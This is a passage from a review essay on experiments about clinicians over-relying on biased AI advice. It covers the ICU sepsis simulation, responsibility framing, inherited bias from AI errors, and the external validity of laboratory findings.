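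Later papers have interpreted the experiment less cautiously. Turchi and colleagues cite it to support the view that over-reliance may come from how studies are structured. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, draw almost the opposite conclusion. They write that over-reliance grew even when people had only short interactions spread over a longer period, and infer that ready-made recommendations make it hard for users to stay engaged. They do not mention the group in which over-reliance fell slightly. The experiment had only 47 participants and its result was unclear, so it cannot settle the question.

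Long series of cases cannot explain much of the medical evidence. Clinicians saw only eight cases in the crisis hotline experiment, nine in the respiratory failure experiment and six in the Pakistani trial, so they had little time to become complacent.

Some evidence also suggests that over-reliance varies more between people than with fatigue. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that participants' over-reliance in the first half of a 20-minute study predicted their over-reliance in the second half.

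The complaint about dull, repetitive tasks may fit non-medical research better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on reliance, reports that most of them used novices, who have no professional habit of checking. Long series of cases also occur in some real clinical work. A radiologist can spend a whole shift reading one image after another, although a dentist may see only one puzzling lesion in a week.

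### Missing patient information

A case with few facts could increase over-reliance by making the decision harder. Zhang and Reicherts describe two earlier studies in which people often relied on AI appropriately for easy decisions but over-relied on it for difficult ones. People who were very unsure of the answer had little basis for questioning the recommendation. A clinician who lacks the usual information might be in the same position.

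*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), which describes a test of AI on 200 written cases, lists some of what such cases leave out: questioning the patient step by step, interpreting scans and physical signs, adjusting treatment over several visits, and considering the patient's preferences. Any of these could alert a doctor that a recommendation does not fit the patient.

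*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of withholding a patient's clinical history. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients on an interface much like the one radiologists normally use. For some X-rays they also received the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and for some they received an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease. The researchers assigned the two independently, so they could see whether radiologists relied less on the AI when they had the history.

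Having the patient's history brought the radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the consensus of five chest specialists. But it did not significantly change how far they moved towards the AI's estimates, which was about 18% of the gap between their own estimates and the AI's.

This experiment is the best available test of the argument about missing context, and its result counts against the critics. But the AI was a real system with no planted errors, so the experiment measured the AI's general influence. The history might help more when the advice is badly wrong. Reading laboratory results also differs from examining a patient.

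The same experiment casts doubt on the broader claim that artificial tasks make people defer to machines. Most of the radiologists read 60 X-rays in a row, under conditions that critics would consider ideal for over-reliance, yet they gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also mistakenly treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image. Because of these two mistakes, the AI did not improve their accuracy on average, even though it was more accurate than 78% of them. Its estimates helped when they indicated with high confidence that a disease was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain.

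### Dangerous advice in a simulated intensive care unit

The critics can cite a study with a far more realistic setting. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) brought 38 intensive care physicians into a simulation suite in London. Each physician had a patient mannequin to examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a bedside nurse, played by a researcher who gave scripted answers.

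The simulated patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians first set hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a recommendation they believed came from an AI and set the doses again. The researchers had in fact written the recommendations. Finally, each physician said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

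Each physician treated six patients and received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, for a total of 152 safe and 76 unsafe recommendations. An unsafe recommendation might be to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient with leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The figure rises to 92% if it includes cases in which they asked for a senior colleague's opinion, assuming the colleague would have rejected the advice. They also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations.

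In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, went from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it.

These results are much more reassuring than those of the mammography experiment, in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. But the unsafe doses were extreme. Festor and colleagues chose extreme doses because experts often disagree about the right dose in sepsis, so a moderate error would have been hard to call an error. They acknowledge that this choice may have inflated the share of unsafe doses that physicians stopped.

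The eye-tracking data also suggest that the errors were easy to see. The 19 physicians with usable recordings looked more at the AI's screen when its recommendation was unsafe than when it was safe, but they did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin. They apparently recognised a dangerous dose without going back to the patient's data, and they might not be able to do that with a subtler bias.

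The physicians had other reasons to be careful. They were under no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that the tool had performed well on past records but had not yet been tested on new patients. A hospital that had bought and installed a tool would probably describe it more favourably. The physicians also wore eye-tracking glasses while a researcher recorded their answers, and the question about stopping the machine may have prompted them to look for danger.

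The physicians rejected 29% of the safe advice, which suggests a general wariness that might not last. Suppose a tool gave unsafe advice 5% of the time and physicians kept rejecting recommendations at the same rates. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would reject about 42 of the 50 unsafe ones and about 275 of the 950 safe ones. Physicians who found that most of their rejections were unnecessary might start to reject fewer recommendations.

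Physicians could reject the AI's advice and still be influenced by it. For example, a physician could refuse to let the AI give a dose that was far too high but still prescribe more than they first intended. The physicians changed their prescriptions in 105 of the 228 trials after seeing the AI's recommendation, and the weight they gave to safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly. Festor and colleagues found that the physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be the ones who asked for senior help, which would offer some protection.

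The simulation shows that intensive care physicians can recognise grossly unsafe doses when they have time and reason to be suspicious. It cannot show that they recognised them because the setting was realistic, since the team did not present the same recommendations to a comparison group in written cases.

### Stakes and accountability

In most of these experiments, participants face no consequences for an error, since no colleague finds out and nobody sues. Critics expect people to check advice more carefully when they have something to lose, and researchers have tried to test this by offering money for correct answers.

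In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) asked 52 members of the public to diagnose an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures. An AI gave the wrong diagnosis for 12 of 40 images. One group could earn a £1.50 bonus and read that the disease was mild. The other could earn £4.50 and read that it was life-threatening and required invasive treatment.

The people with more at stake took longer over each diagnosis, as Johnson had predicted, but they accepted more of the AI's wrong answers, perhaps because the pressure made them doubt themselves and defer to the AI. However, the two groups rated the task as about equally important, so the bonus and the frightening description may not have made the stakes feel much higher.

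Money had a more favourable effect in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). When people could earn money for correct answers, they asked for the AI's advice less often, and those with access to it answered correctly more often. Access to the advice still lowered accuracy, with or without the money.

Paying professionals for accuracy seems to have little effect. Agarwal and colleagues offered some of their radiologists a chance at a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference to the results. They also compared their participants with the hospital radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for real patients and found no discernible difference in accuracy. The fact that the patients' treatment was already over does not seem to have made the radiologists in this experiment careless.

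A bonus is still a poor substitute for responsibility for a patient. Liu and Wu (2026) simulated that responsibility more closely in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, a randomised experiment that varied who would be held responsible for a mistake. They gave 96 Chinese physicians, in four groups of 24, ten written cases adapted from the national licensing examination. The physicians made a diagnosis, saw the diagnosis and reasoning of ChatGPT (GPT-5.2), and could revise their answer if the two diagnoses differed.

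| Group | Who was responsible | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No statement about responsibility | 59.2% | – |
| Full | The physician alone | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to 9.8) |
| Equal | The physician and the AI's developers equally | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to 0.7) |
| Dynamic | Reminders of responsibility when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% | +12.5 (4.3 to 20.7) |

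Making physicians fully responsible made almost no difference to their diagnoses, although the confidence interval leaves room for a moderate benefit or harm. If people over-relied because they did not feel responsible, it should have helped. Sharing responsibility equally may have made diagnoses worse. Physicians in that group were also more poorly calibrated, meaning their confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right. Liu and Wu suggest that these physicians left part of the checking to the AI, but the experiment did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

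The reminders produced the only clear improvement, slightly more than one extra correct diagnosis per physician. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than those in the other two groups. The physicians who received reminders apparently made better choices about when to change. A reminder at the moment of disagreement may work because it makes people stop and think, regardless of its message about responsibility.

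Liu and Wu reported accuracy across all ten cases but not separately for those in which ChatGPT was wrong, so their results do not directly measure over-reliance. The physicians also knew that the on-screen statement about responsibility would not bind them in court. The experiment shows that the wording of such a statement can affect decisions, but it could not reproduce the fear of harming a patient or being sued.

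Aviation researchers had met a similar problem much earlier. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots through simulated flights in which automated systems created opportunities for error. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Real liability might not make doctors more sceptical of AI either. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 2,808 people to judge a fictional malpractice case. A patient with ovarian cancer had come to harm after chemotherapy, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected an AI's recommended dose. The participants were American and German laypeople and German physicians, because juries of laypeople usually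 decide such cases in the United States, while German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. On a seven-point scale, American laypeople rated the doctor who accepted it 5.45 on average and the doctor who rejected it 4.74. German physicians gave average ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, the groups rated accepting and rejecting it similarly.

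These were survey answers, not verdicts, but they suggest that the threat of a lawsuit could push doctors towards a machine's advice when it matches standard practice. Biased advice often will match it. For example, a tool might recommend the standard dose to a group of patients for whom it is too high. A doctor who suspected the error would have to go against both the tool and standard practice, and might find that decision harder to defend in court.

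## The view that the experiments understate the danger

Clinicians may use the same AI tool every working day for years, but most experiments on biased advice end after one short session. Some harms may take longer to develop. Over months, clinicians might pick up a tool's errors and repeat them when working without it. They might also take their patients' outcomes as proof that the tool is right, or stop checking its advice because it is seldom wrong.

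Experiments support the first two of these worries, at least over a few dozen cases. The third rests mainly on reasoning, and people can accept a larger share of wrong advice but still come to less harm overall, which complicates it.

Few researchers have examined how the effect of machine advice changes over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions published since 2023, more than half of them medical. About 75% of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written cases, and in the median trial each person made 28 decisions. Researchers tested whether the effect of the advice changed with repeated use or lingered after they withdrew it in only 51 trials (18.6%).

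Wang and Baiocchi separate effects that a simple average mixes together. The immediate effect is the difference advice makes to someone who has never had it before. The habituation effect is the further difference from having had it on every earlier case. The skilling effect is the difference that remains after a person loses the tool, compared with never having had it. For example, a tool might raise accuracy by 5 percentage points at first, which is all a study of first-time users would measure. Habituation might then lower accuracy by 8 points, leaving clinicians 3 points worse off than with no tool.

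Even a long experiment can miss part of the habituation if it mixes cases with advice and cases without. Suppose that full exposure would eventually make people 20 percentage points more likely to accept wrong advice. In Wang and Baiocchi's simplified model of growing automation bias, people who receive advice on a random half of their cases develop only half of that increase. The experiment would understate acceptance of wrong advice in a hospital where the tool is always on by 10 percentage points.

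### Learning the machine's errors

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) ran three experiments to test whether people keep making a machine's systematic errors after its advice stops. They call this effect inherited bias.

Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture was a grid of 2,500 cells in two colours, dark pink and light yellow, in proportions from 80% dark and 20% light (80/20) to 20/80. Half the participants learned that a sample with more dark cells was positive and one with more light cells was negative, and the other half learned the opposite rule. Everyone practised first, and the researchers excluded anyone who twice failed to classify at least five of six samples correctly.

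In the first experiment, 169 psychology students classified 60 samples. Half of the students also saw a fictitious AI's diagnosis above each picture. The diagnosis was correct for 50 samples and wrong for all ten 40/60 samples, so the AI was biased in the strict sense. A student who had learned that mostly light samples were negative would see a mostly light sample labelled positive. Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of these ten samples, compared with 0.7 for students without it.

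The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added a phase of 25 samples in which nobody received advice. While the AI gave advice, the assisted group misclassified 35% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 6% in the unassisted group. After the advice stopped, the assisted group still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% in the unassisted group. Both groups made almost no errors on the other samples, so carelessness alone does not explain the assisted group's errors.

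The averages don't show how widely participants differed. With the AI on, the standard deviation of the error rate was 39 percentage points, which suggests that some participants followed the wrong label nearly every time and others almost never did.

The phase without advice also contained five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. These 50/50 samples had no correct answer, and the AI had never labelled one. People who had used the AI put 58% of them in the category that the AI had wrongly given to the 40/60 samples, compared with 43% in the other group. The error had spread to cases that resembled the ones the AI got wrong. In a hospital, those might be borderline patients, the ones clinicians are least sure about.

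In the third experiment, 197 people classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, and the researchers varied the order. They expected people who worked alone first to be better protected from the AI's bias. These people misclassified 7% of the 40/60 samples alone and 37% with the AI, so having just done the task well gave them no visible protection. People who started with the AI misclassified 37% of these samples with it and 33% after it was turned off, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

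Later experiments with the same task produced the same pattern. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) tested 86 first- and third-year medical students, who might be expected to take a diagnostic task more seriously. The third experiment in Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) moved the AI's error to the 60/40 samples. A warning about AI errors weakened the inherited bias in that experiment, so the table gives the results for the AI users who received no warning.

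| Experiment | Group | Errors in the first phase, on samples the AI always got wrong | Errors in the second phase, on the same kind of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, Experiment 2 | AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| | No AI throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, Experiment 3 | AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| | No AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |
| Vicente and colleagues, 2025, medical students | AI, then no AI | 35% | 26% |
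| | No AI throughout | 1% | 1% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, Experiment 3 | AI, then no AI | 35% | 24% |
| | No AI throughout | 4% | 6% |

The medical students also carried the error over to the 50/50 samples more strongly than participants in the second 2023 experiment. Students who had used the AI classified 76% of these samples in the direction of its bias, compared with 39% for students who had not.

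Inherited bias has two plausible explanations. People may have stopped looking closely at the samples while the AI was on and needed time to start again, or they may have learned a rule from the AI, roughly that a sample with a slight majority of light cells counts as positive. Vicente and Matute point out that if people had only stopped looking closely, errors should have fallen steadily once they were working alone, which did not happen in the third experiment. The bias also spread to the 50/50 samples, which fits a learned rule better. This matters for hospitals because a lapse of attention would probably pass quickly, whereas someone who has learned a wrong rule may need to find out that it is wrong.

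People can inherit a machine's bias even when they commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. Fifty participants then worked with an AI that was heavily biased towards answering "more sad". They answered first, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their first answers were "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they worked with the AI, 50.7% in the first block of trials with it and 61.4% in the last. Other participants, who saw answers from people instead of the AI, showed no such drift.

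Von Felten and colleagues had suspected that first answers might shift in this way. Measures of over-reliance that depend on first answers can miss the harm from such a shift. Suppose a clinician receives 100 wrong recommendations early in the year, starts with the correct answer in 80 of those cases and abandons it in 20 of them. Measured over-reliance is 25% (20 of 80), and 40 final answers are wrong. Later in the year, the clinician has absorbed some of the tool's bias, starts with the correct answer in 60 of 100 such cases and abandons it in 15 of them. Now 55 final answers are wrong, but measured over-reliance is still 25% because the measure leaves out the errors the clinician has learned to make without being prompted by the tool.

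People may not notice when biased advice changes their judgement. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 participants judged what share of moving dots was drifting to the right, and worked with an accurate algorithm, a biased one and an erratic one. They believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had changed their judgements by about the same amount.

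### Learning from outcomes

Clinicians see what happens to some of their patients, so a tool that is repeatedly wrong about one group should in time produce a pattern of surprising outcomes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would notice such a pattern.

Physicians recruited online, with more than ten years' experience on average, took part in two experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered. The classification was meaningless, because the drug was no more effective in one class than in the other.

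In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but the average rating was 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

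The physicians' own choices made the false classification look true. The table shows what the average physician would have seen if patients had recovered at exactly the programmed rates.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated, of 30 | 26.8 | 16.7 |
| Recoveries among treated patients | 18.8 (70%) | 11.7 (70%) |
| Patients left untreated, of 30 | 3.2 | 13.3 |
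| Recoveries among untreated patients | 0.6 (20%) | 2.7 (20%) |
| All recoveries | 19.4 | 14.4 |

A physician who remembered only how many patients recovered in each class would recall about 19 in one and 14 in the other, just as the AI had implied. But those five extra recoveries came from giving the drug more often. To discover the mistake, the physician would have had to look only at treated patients and notice that 70% recovered in both classes.

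A physician also needs untreated patients for comparison to learn whether a drug works at all. *When Success Is Not Enough*, an article on how people judge treatments, gives the standard calculation as the probability of the outcome with the treatment minus the probability without it. The average physician left only three of the highly sensitive patients untreated, too few to estimate the probability without treatment. A physician who treated every highly sensitive patient would have had no comparison.

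In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether they received it or not. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 0.

A shortage of untreated patients cannot fully explain this result. The average physician left about 19 of the 30 less sensitive patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered anyway. Physicians therefore had evidence that the drug was useless, but they seem to have given it little weight. The ratings for the highly sensitive class were also close to 70 in both experiments, although the drug worked in only one of them. One would expect this if many physicians reported how often treated patients recovered and ignored how often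 untreated patients did.

*The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, an earlier study of members of the public by the same team, describes how this illusion arises. When people give a treatment often and patients often recover, the two coincide many times by chance, so the treatment seems to work. Biased advice can strengthen the illusion by concentrating treatment on one class of patients.

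Similar reasoning applies to diagnosis. Suppose 10% of both men and women with chest pain have heart disease, but a biased tool rates women as low risk. If clinicians send 80 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women for further tests, and the tests are reliable, they will find about eight cases among the men and three among the women. Heart disease will then appear rarer in women in the hospital's records, as the tool predicted. The records will omit the other seven or so women with heart disease unless they return sicker, and some may go to a different hospital instead.

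The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiment saw every outcome immediately, which made learning easier than it is in most clinics. The experiment therefore probably understates how hard it is to learn from patients' outcomes that a tool is biased.

### When errors are rare

The tools in experiments are usually wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and people may check more carefully when errors are frequent. If each check takes two minutes and 30% of recommendations are wrong, a clinician who checks everything will find an error about every seven minutes. If 3% are wrong, finding one will take more than an hour on average. Many clinicians would eventually decide to use the time for something else. They could therefore accept a larger share of wrong advice in a hospital than in an experiment.

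Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, provide some indirect support for this. In an online experiment with 290 participants, they compared an AI that gave recommendations with one that helped people weigh hypotheses. Accuracy was the same with both, but people who received recommendations required less evidence before deciding, and experts were as susceptible as novices. A researcher who measured only accuracy would have missed the change. The experiment did not test whether rare errors lower people's standards further.

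The tissue experiments cannot settle that question either. The AI was wrong for 17% of samples in the second experiment of 2023 and 25% in the third, and participants followed its errors about equally often. But the AI was also wrong for 17% of samples in the first experiment, and the students in that experiment followed it much less. Differences between the groups of participants evidently mattered at least as much as this small difference in error rates.

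Even if people do accept more wrong advice when errors are rare, it does not follow that patients come to more harm. The number of wrong decisions depends on both rates:

wrong decisions per 100 cases = wrong recommendations per 100 cases × share of them accepted

If an experimental tool is wrong in 30% of cases and people accept half of its errors, they make 15 wrong decisions per 100 cases. A hospital's tool might be wrong in only 3% of cases, with clinicians accepting 70% of its errors, which gives about two wrong decisions per 100. Over-reliance, which researchers usually report as the share of errors accepted, is higher in the hospital, but wrong decisions are more than 85% lower. Even if clinicians accepted every error, they would make only three wrong decisions per 100 cases.

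An experiment can therefore understate how readily clinicians accept wrong advice and still overstate how often they will make wrong decisions because of it. Estimating how many patients are at risk requires the real tool's error rate, which experiments with scripted advice cannot measure.

Bias makes the comparison less reassuring. Suppose the hospital's errors all fall on one group that makes up 6% of its patients. Among 1,000 patients, the tool would give 30 wrong recommendations, all for the 60 people in that group. If clinicians accepted 70% of them, 21 of the 60 would receive a wrong decision, or 35%. Across all 1,000 patients, the rate would still be about 2%. The hospital's tool would be more dangerous for patients in that group than the experimental tool would be for any patient, because the experimental tool's errors are scattered.

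### Invented diseases and short sessions

Critics of this view can reply that physicians lack the knowledge that normally protects patients when the disease is invented. A cardiologist who read that women seldom respond to a familiar heart drug could check that claim against clinical trials, guidelines and years of experience with patients. The physicians in the drug experiments had only a label and an outcome to go on. Vinas and colleagues accept this and add that following the AI may have been reasonable because the disease was unfamiliar. They did not tell the physicians whether the AI had been tested, and they suspect that most assumed it had.

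The small number of patients supports this defence for the first experiment. The average physician treated about 27 patients in one class and 17 in the other, so random variation alone would make the two recovery rates differ by 10 percentage points or more roughly half the time. A physician who had good reason to trust the classification could not have ruled out a modest real difference. The defence is weaker for the second experiment, because physicians were told that nobody had yet proved the drug effective and still rated a useless drug as moderately effective or better.

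Missing knowledge is also a less convincing explanation for inherited bias, because the participants in the tissue experiments knew the rule, had practised it and could see the cells, and people without the AI made few mistakes. But the participants had learned the rule only minutes earlier. AI advice may lead people to abandon a new rule much more easily than it would lead a radiologist to abandon one applied for twenty years.

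The stronger objection is that inherited bias that lasts for a few minutes might be gone by the next morning. Vicente and Matute's online participants in 2026 finished the whole task in 13 or 14 minutes on average, and the phase without advice came right after the phase with it. Vicente and colleagues call for retesting people after a washout period, a gap long enough for temporary effects to fade. Their medical students also received no feedback on their answers, so no one told them that the AI had been wrong. A doctor who had picked up the same error might learn of it from a biopsy or a colleague.

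Longer use could even make people better at judging a tool. When Glickman and Sharot's participants worked with the accurate algorithm, the average error in their own estimates of the moving dots fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. The medical students who had used the AI later made slightly fewer mistakes than the others on the samples it had labelled correctly, although there was little room for improvement. Wang and Baiocchi treat growing automation bias as only one possibility. People might also tire of a tool's mistakes and begin to ignore it, or learn which of its recommendations to trust.

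To distinguish these possibilities, they propose a trial in which some clinicians always have the tool, some never do, and the rest gain or lose it at randomly assigned times. Such a trial could measure habituation and any inherited bias directly, but it would have to be large. In their simulations of growing automation bias, this design needed at least about 175 participants to estimate a tool's overall effect more accurately than randomising case by case, even when full exposure made people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with the tool. When full exposure added only 5 points, the design needed about 3,700 participants. The median trial in their review had 89 participants.

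## The view that experiments test causes and not rates

Some methodologists argue that an experiment can show that biased advice can change clinicians' decisions, but that nobody should expect it to show how often this happens in a hospital. They reject the premise shared by the views described so far, which all treat an experiment as an estimate of what happens in clinics and disagree about whether that estimate is about right, too high or too low.

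This answers many complaints about artificial tasks. It also means giving up the number that hospitals and regulators most need.

### Testing what can happen

*In Defense of External Invalidity* (Mook, 1983) is the classic defence of artificial experiments. Mook, a psychologist, argued that critics often fault experiments for failing to generalise when the researchers never intended them to. An opinion poll estimates a quantity, so its sample has to resemble the electorate. An experiment may instead test whether something can happen at all, or whether people in a laboratory behave as a theory predicts. The result can then be interesting even if the effect rarely occurs outside the laboratory.

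This kind of demonstration is most useful against a claim that something cannot happen. If a vendor assured a hospital that trained staff would always catch biased output, one sound experiment in which trained staff missed it would refute the claim, even if the task was artificial.

Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, went further, arguing that a realistic task can be a worse test of a theory than an artificial one. Suppose someone finds a freeway wet and wonders whether it rained or somebody washed the road. Wet streets in a nearby town resemble the wet freeway, but somebody could have washed those too. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree look nothing like a road, but they are much better evidence of rain because washing the road probably wouldn't wet them.

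Vicente and Matute's tissue experiments included a test like this, using grids with equal numbers of dark and light cells. Pathologists will never have to diagnose such a grid, but participants' answers suggested that they had learned a wrong rule from the AI and had not merely stopped looking closely. More realistic slides might not have separated the two explanations.

Chow contrasts this kind of experiment with an agricultural trial, in which researchers apply a fertiliser to a test plot to see whether it improves the yield. The soil and seeds in the plot then have to resemble those on real farms. Much of the medical research on biased advice is closer to a fertiliser trial. Adam and colleagues gave clinicians the kind of advice a real tool might give and drew conclusions about the danger of using such tools. Mook's defence does not cover that inference, so it matters how closely their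 task resembles real care.

### Four dimensions of external validity

Social scientists often divide external validity into four dimensions: people, treatments, outcomes and contexts. No experiment is valid for every purpose, so researchers first have to say which people, treatments, outcomes and contexts they want to draw conclusions about.

In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues on acute respiratory failure, biased predictions reduced diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points. An emergency department might want to know whether a tool that overestimates the likelihood of pneumonia in patients over 80 would have the same effect on its own doctors.

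| Dimension | In the experiment | In the emergency department | The size of the effect carries over if |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Hospital clinicians who agreed to take part | Every emergency doctor on duty | Both groups are equally susceptible, or researchers can adjust for the difference |
| Treatment | Three biased predictions in one session | Predictions on every shift, many of them correct | Both versions of the advice influence decisions equally |
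| Outcome | The diagnosis of a written case | What happens to the patient | The advice affects patients' health as much as it affects diagnoses |
| Context | One clinician with a case description | Nurses, laboratory tests, crowding and a later review on the ward | Nothing in the department strengthens or weakens the effect |

Differences between people are the easiest to correct for. Suppose biased advice reduces accuracy by 15 percentage points among junior doctors and 5 among senior ones. If 80% of the participants in an experiment were junior, the average drop would be 13 points. In a department where 40% of the doctors were junior, it would be 9. This calculation works only if researchers know which characteristics make people more likely to take part and more susceptible to biased advice. Gaube and colleagues found no such characteristic among the doctors in their X-ray study, so it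 is unclear what researchers should adjust for.

The same method cannot correct for context. Every participant worked without a nurse or a ward team, so the data contain no information about the difference such colleagues would make. The researchers could have estimated that difference by giving a random half of the participants a colleague to consult.

Measuring a different outcome could make the effect smaller or larger. An emergency doctor who is unsure whether a patient has pneumonia or heart failure may treat both until the test results arrive, so a patient with a wrong diagnosis can still get the right treatment. In the experiment, however, correct treatment choices fell more than correct diagnoses did.

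### Direction and size

A hospital can rely on the size of an experimental effect only if all four conditions hold, at least roughly. The direction of the effect generalises more easily. If emergency doctors lost 3 points of accuracy instead of 11, the estimate would be badly wrong, but the advice would still be harmful.

Researchers can test the direction by repeating a comparison with different people, treatments, outcomes or contexts. If there are K variations, they calculate a one-sided p-value for each (the probability of a result at least this strong in the predicted direction if there were no effect) and rank these from smallest to largest. The p-value for the claim that the direction holds in at least r of the variations is then:

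(K − r + 1) × the r-th smallest p-value

Suppose five variations give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.30. The combined p-value is 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 for at least three variations and 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 for at least four. At the usual 5% threshold, the researchers could claim that the direction holds in at least three of the five.

Advice that is simply wrong will almost certainly lower average accuracy. Clinicians who follow it make a mistake, while those who ignore it do no worse than they would have without it. Average accuracy could rise only if wrong advice prompted clinicians to think harder. Another experiment showing that wrong advice lowers accuracy therefore adds little unless it also helps to show how much accuracy falls, or for whom.

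The direction of the effect is uncertain when researchers study a whole tool, since its good advice might outweigh its bad advice. It is also uncertain for disparities between groups of patients. In the crisis hotline experiment, the disparity for Muslim men appeared with biased recommendations but not with biased flags, which suggests that changing the style of advice could remove the effect.

### How well laboratory effects hold up in psychology

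Psychologists have tested how often laboratory results match results from everyday settings. In 1999 Craig Anderson, James Lindsay and Brad Bushman found a correlation of 0.73 between laboratory and field effects across 38 topics. They took this as evidence that psychologists were discovering truths and not trivialities in the laboratory. In *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, Mitchell (2012) repeated the analysis with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies.

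Mitchell expressed each effect as a correlation, r, between a cause and an outcome, where 0 means no relationship. The table shows how well the laboratory effects predicted the field effects. It leaves out one extreme pair. Including it would have lowered the overall correlation to 0.64.

| Laboratory effects | Comparisons | Correlation with field effects | Effects that changed direction in the field |
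|---|---|---|---|
| All | 216 | 0.71 | 14% |
| Industrial-organisational psychology | 72 | 0.89 | 3% |
| Personality psychology | 22 | 0.83 | 5% |
| Social psychology | 80 | 0.53 | 26% |
| Small (r up to 0.20) | 112 | 0.47 | 23% |
| Medium (r above 0.20, up to 0.40) | 66 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Large (r above 0.40) | 38 | 0.83 | 3% |

The high overall correlation depends heavily on industrial-organisational psychology, the study of people at work, and drops to 0.55 without it. Mitchell could not establish why this subfield did so well, but suggested that its researchers' traditional distrust of laboratory studies might lead them to design better ones.

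Laboratory and field effects can be highly correlated and still differ in size. If every laboratory effect were double the matching field effect, the correlation would be 1. In Mitchell's data, the average effect was 0.17 in both settings, but the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.18. A typical gap between a laboratory effect and its matching field effect was therefore about as large as the average effect.

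Laboratory and field results also agreed well in social science experiments that researchers ran in parallel in both settings. Coppock and Green (2014) reviewed these experiments in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field* and found a rank correlation of 0.73, but warned that the ad hoc way researchers construct such comparisons might distort it.

It is hard to say which row of the table best describes experiments on biased advice. A clinician using software is a person at work, which is encouraging. But the fall in accuracy in the respiratory failure experiment and the racial disparity in the hotline experiment both convert to an r of roughly 0.1, which is small by Mitchell's standard, and nearly a quarter of the small effects in Mitchell's data changed direction in the field. The disparity is more likely to reverse than the fall in accuracy,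 for which a reversal is unlikely for the reason given above. The disparity also resembles the results of the social psychology experiments that held up worst.

### When the decision changes the outcome

Many laboratory tasks have an answer that the participant's decision cannot change. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) call such outcomes decision-independent. One of their examples is an experiment in which people estimated the number of jellybeans with help from an algorithm. A patient's survival, by contrast, is decision-dependent, because it depends partly on the treatment the doctor chooses.

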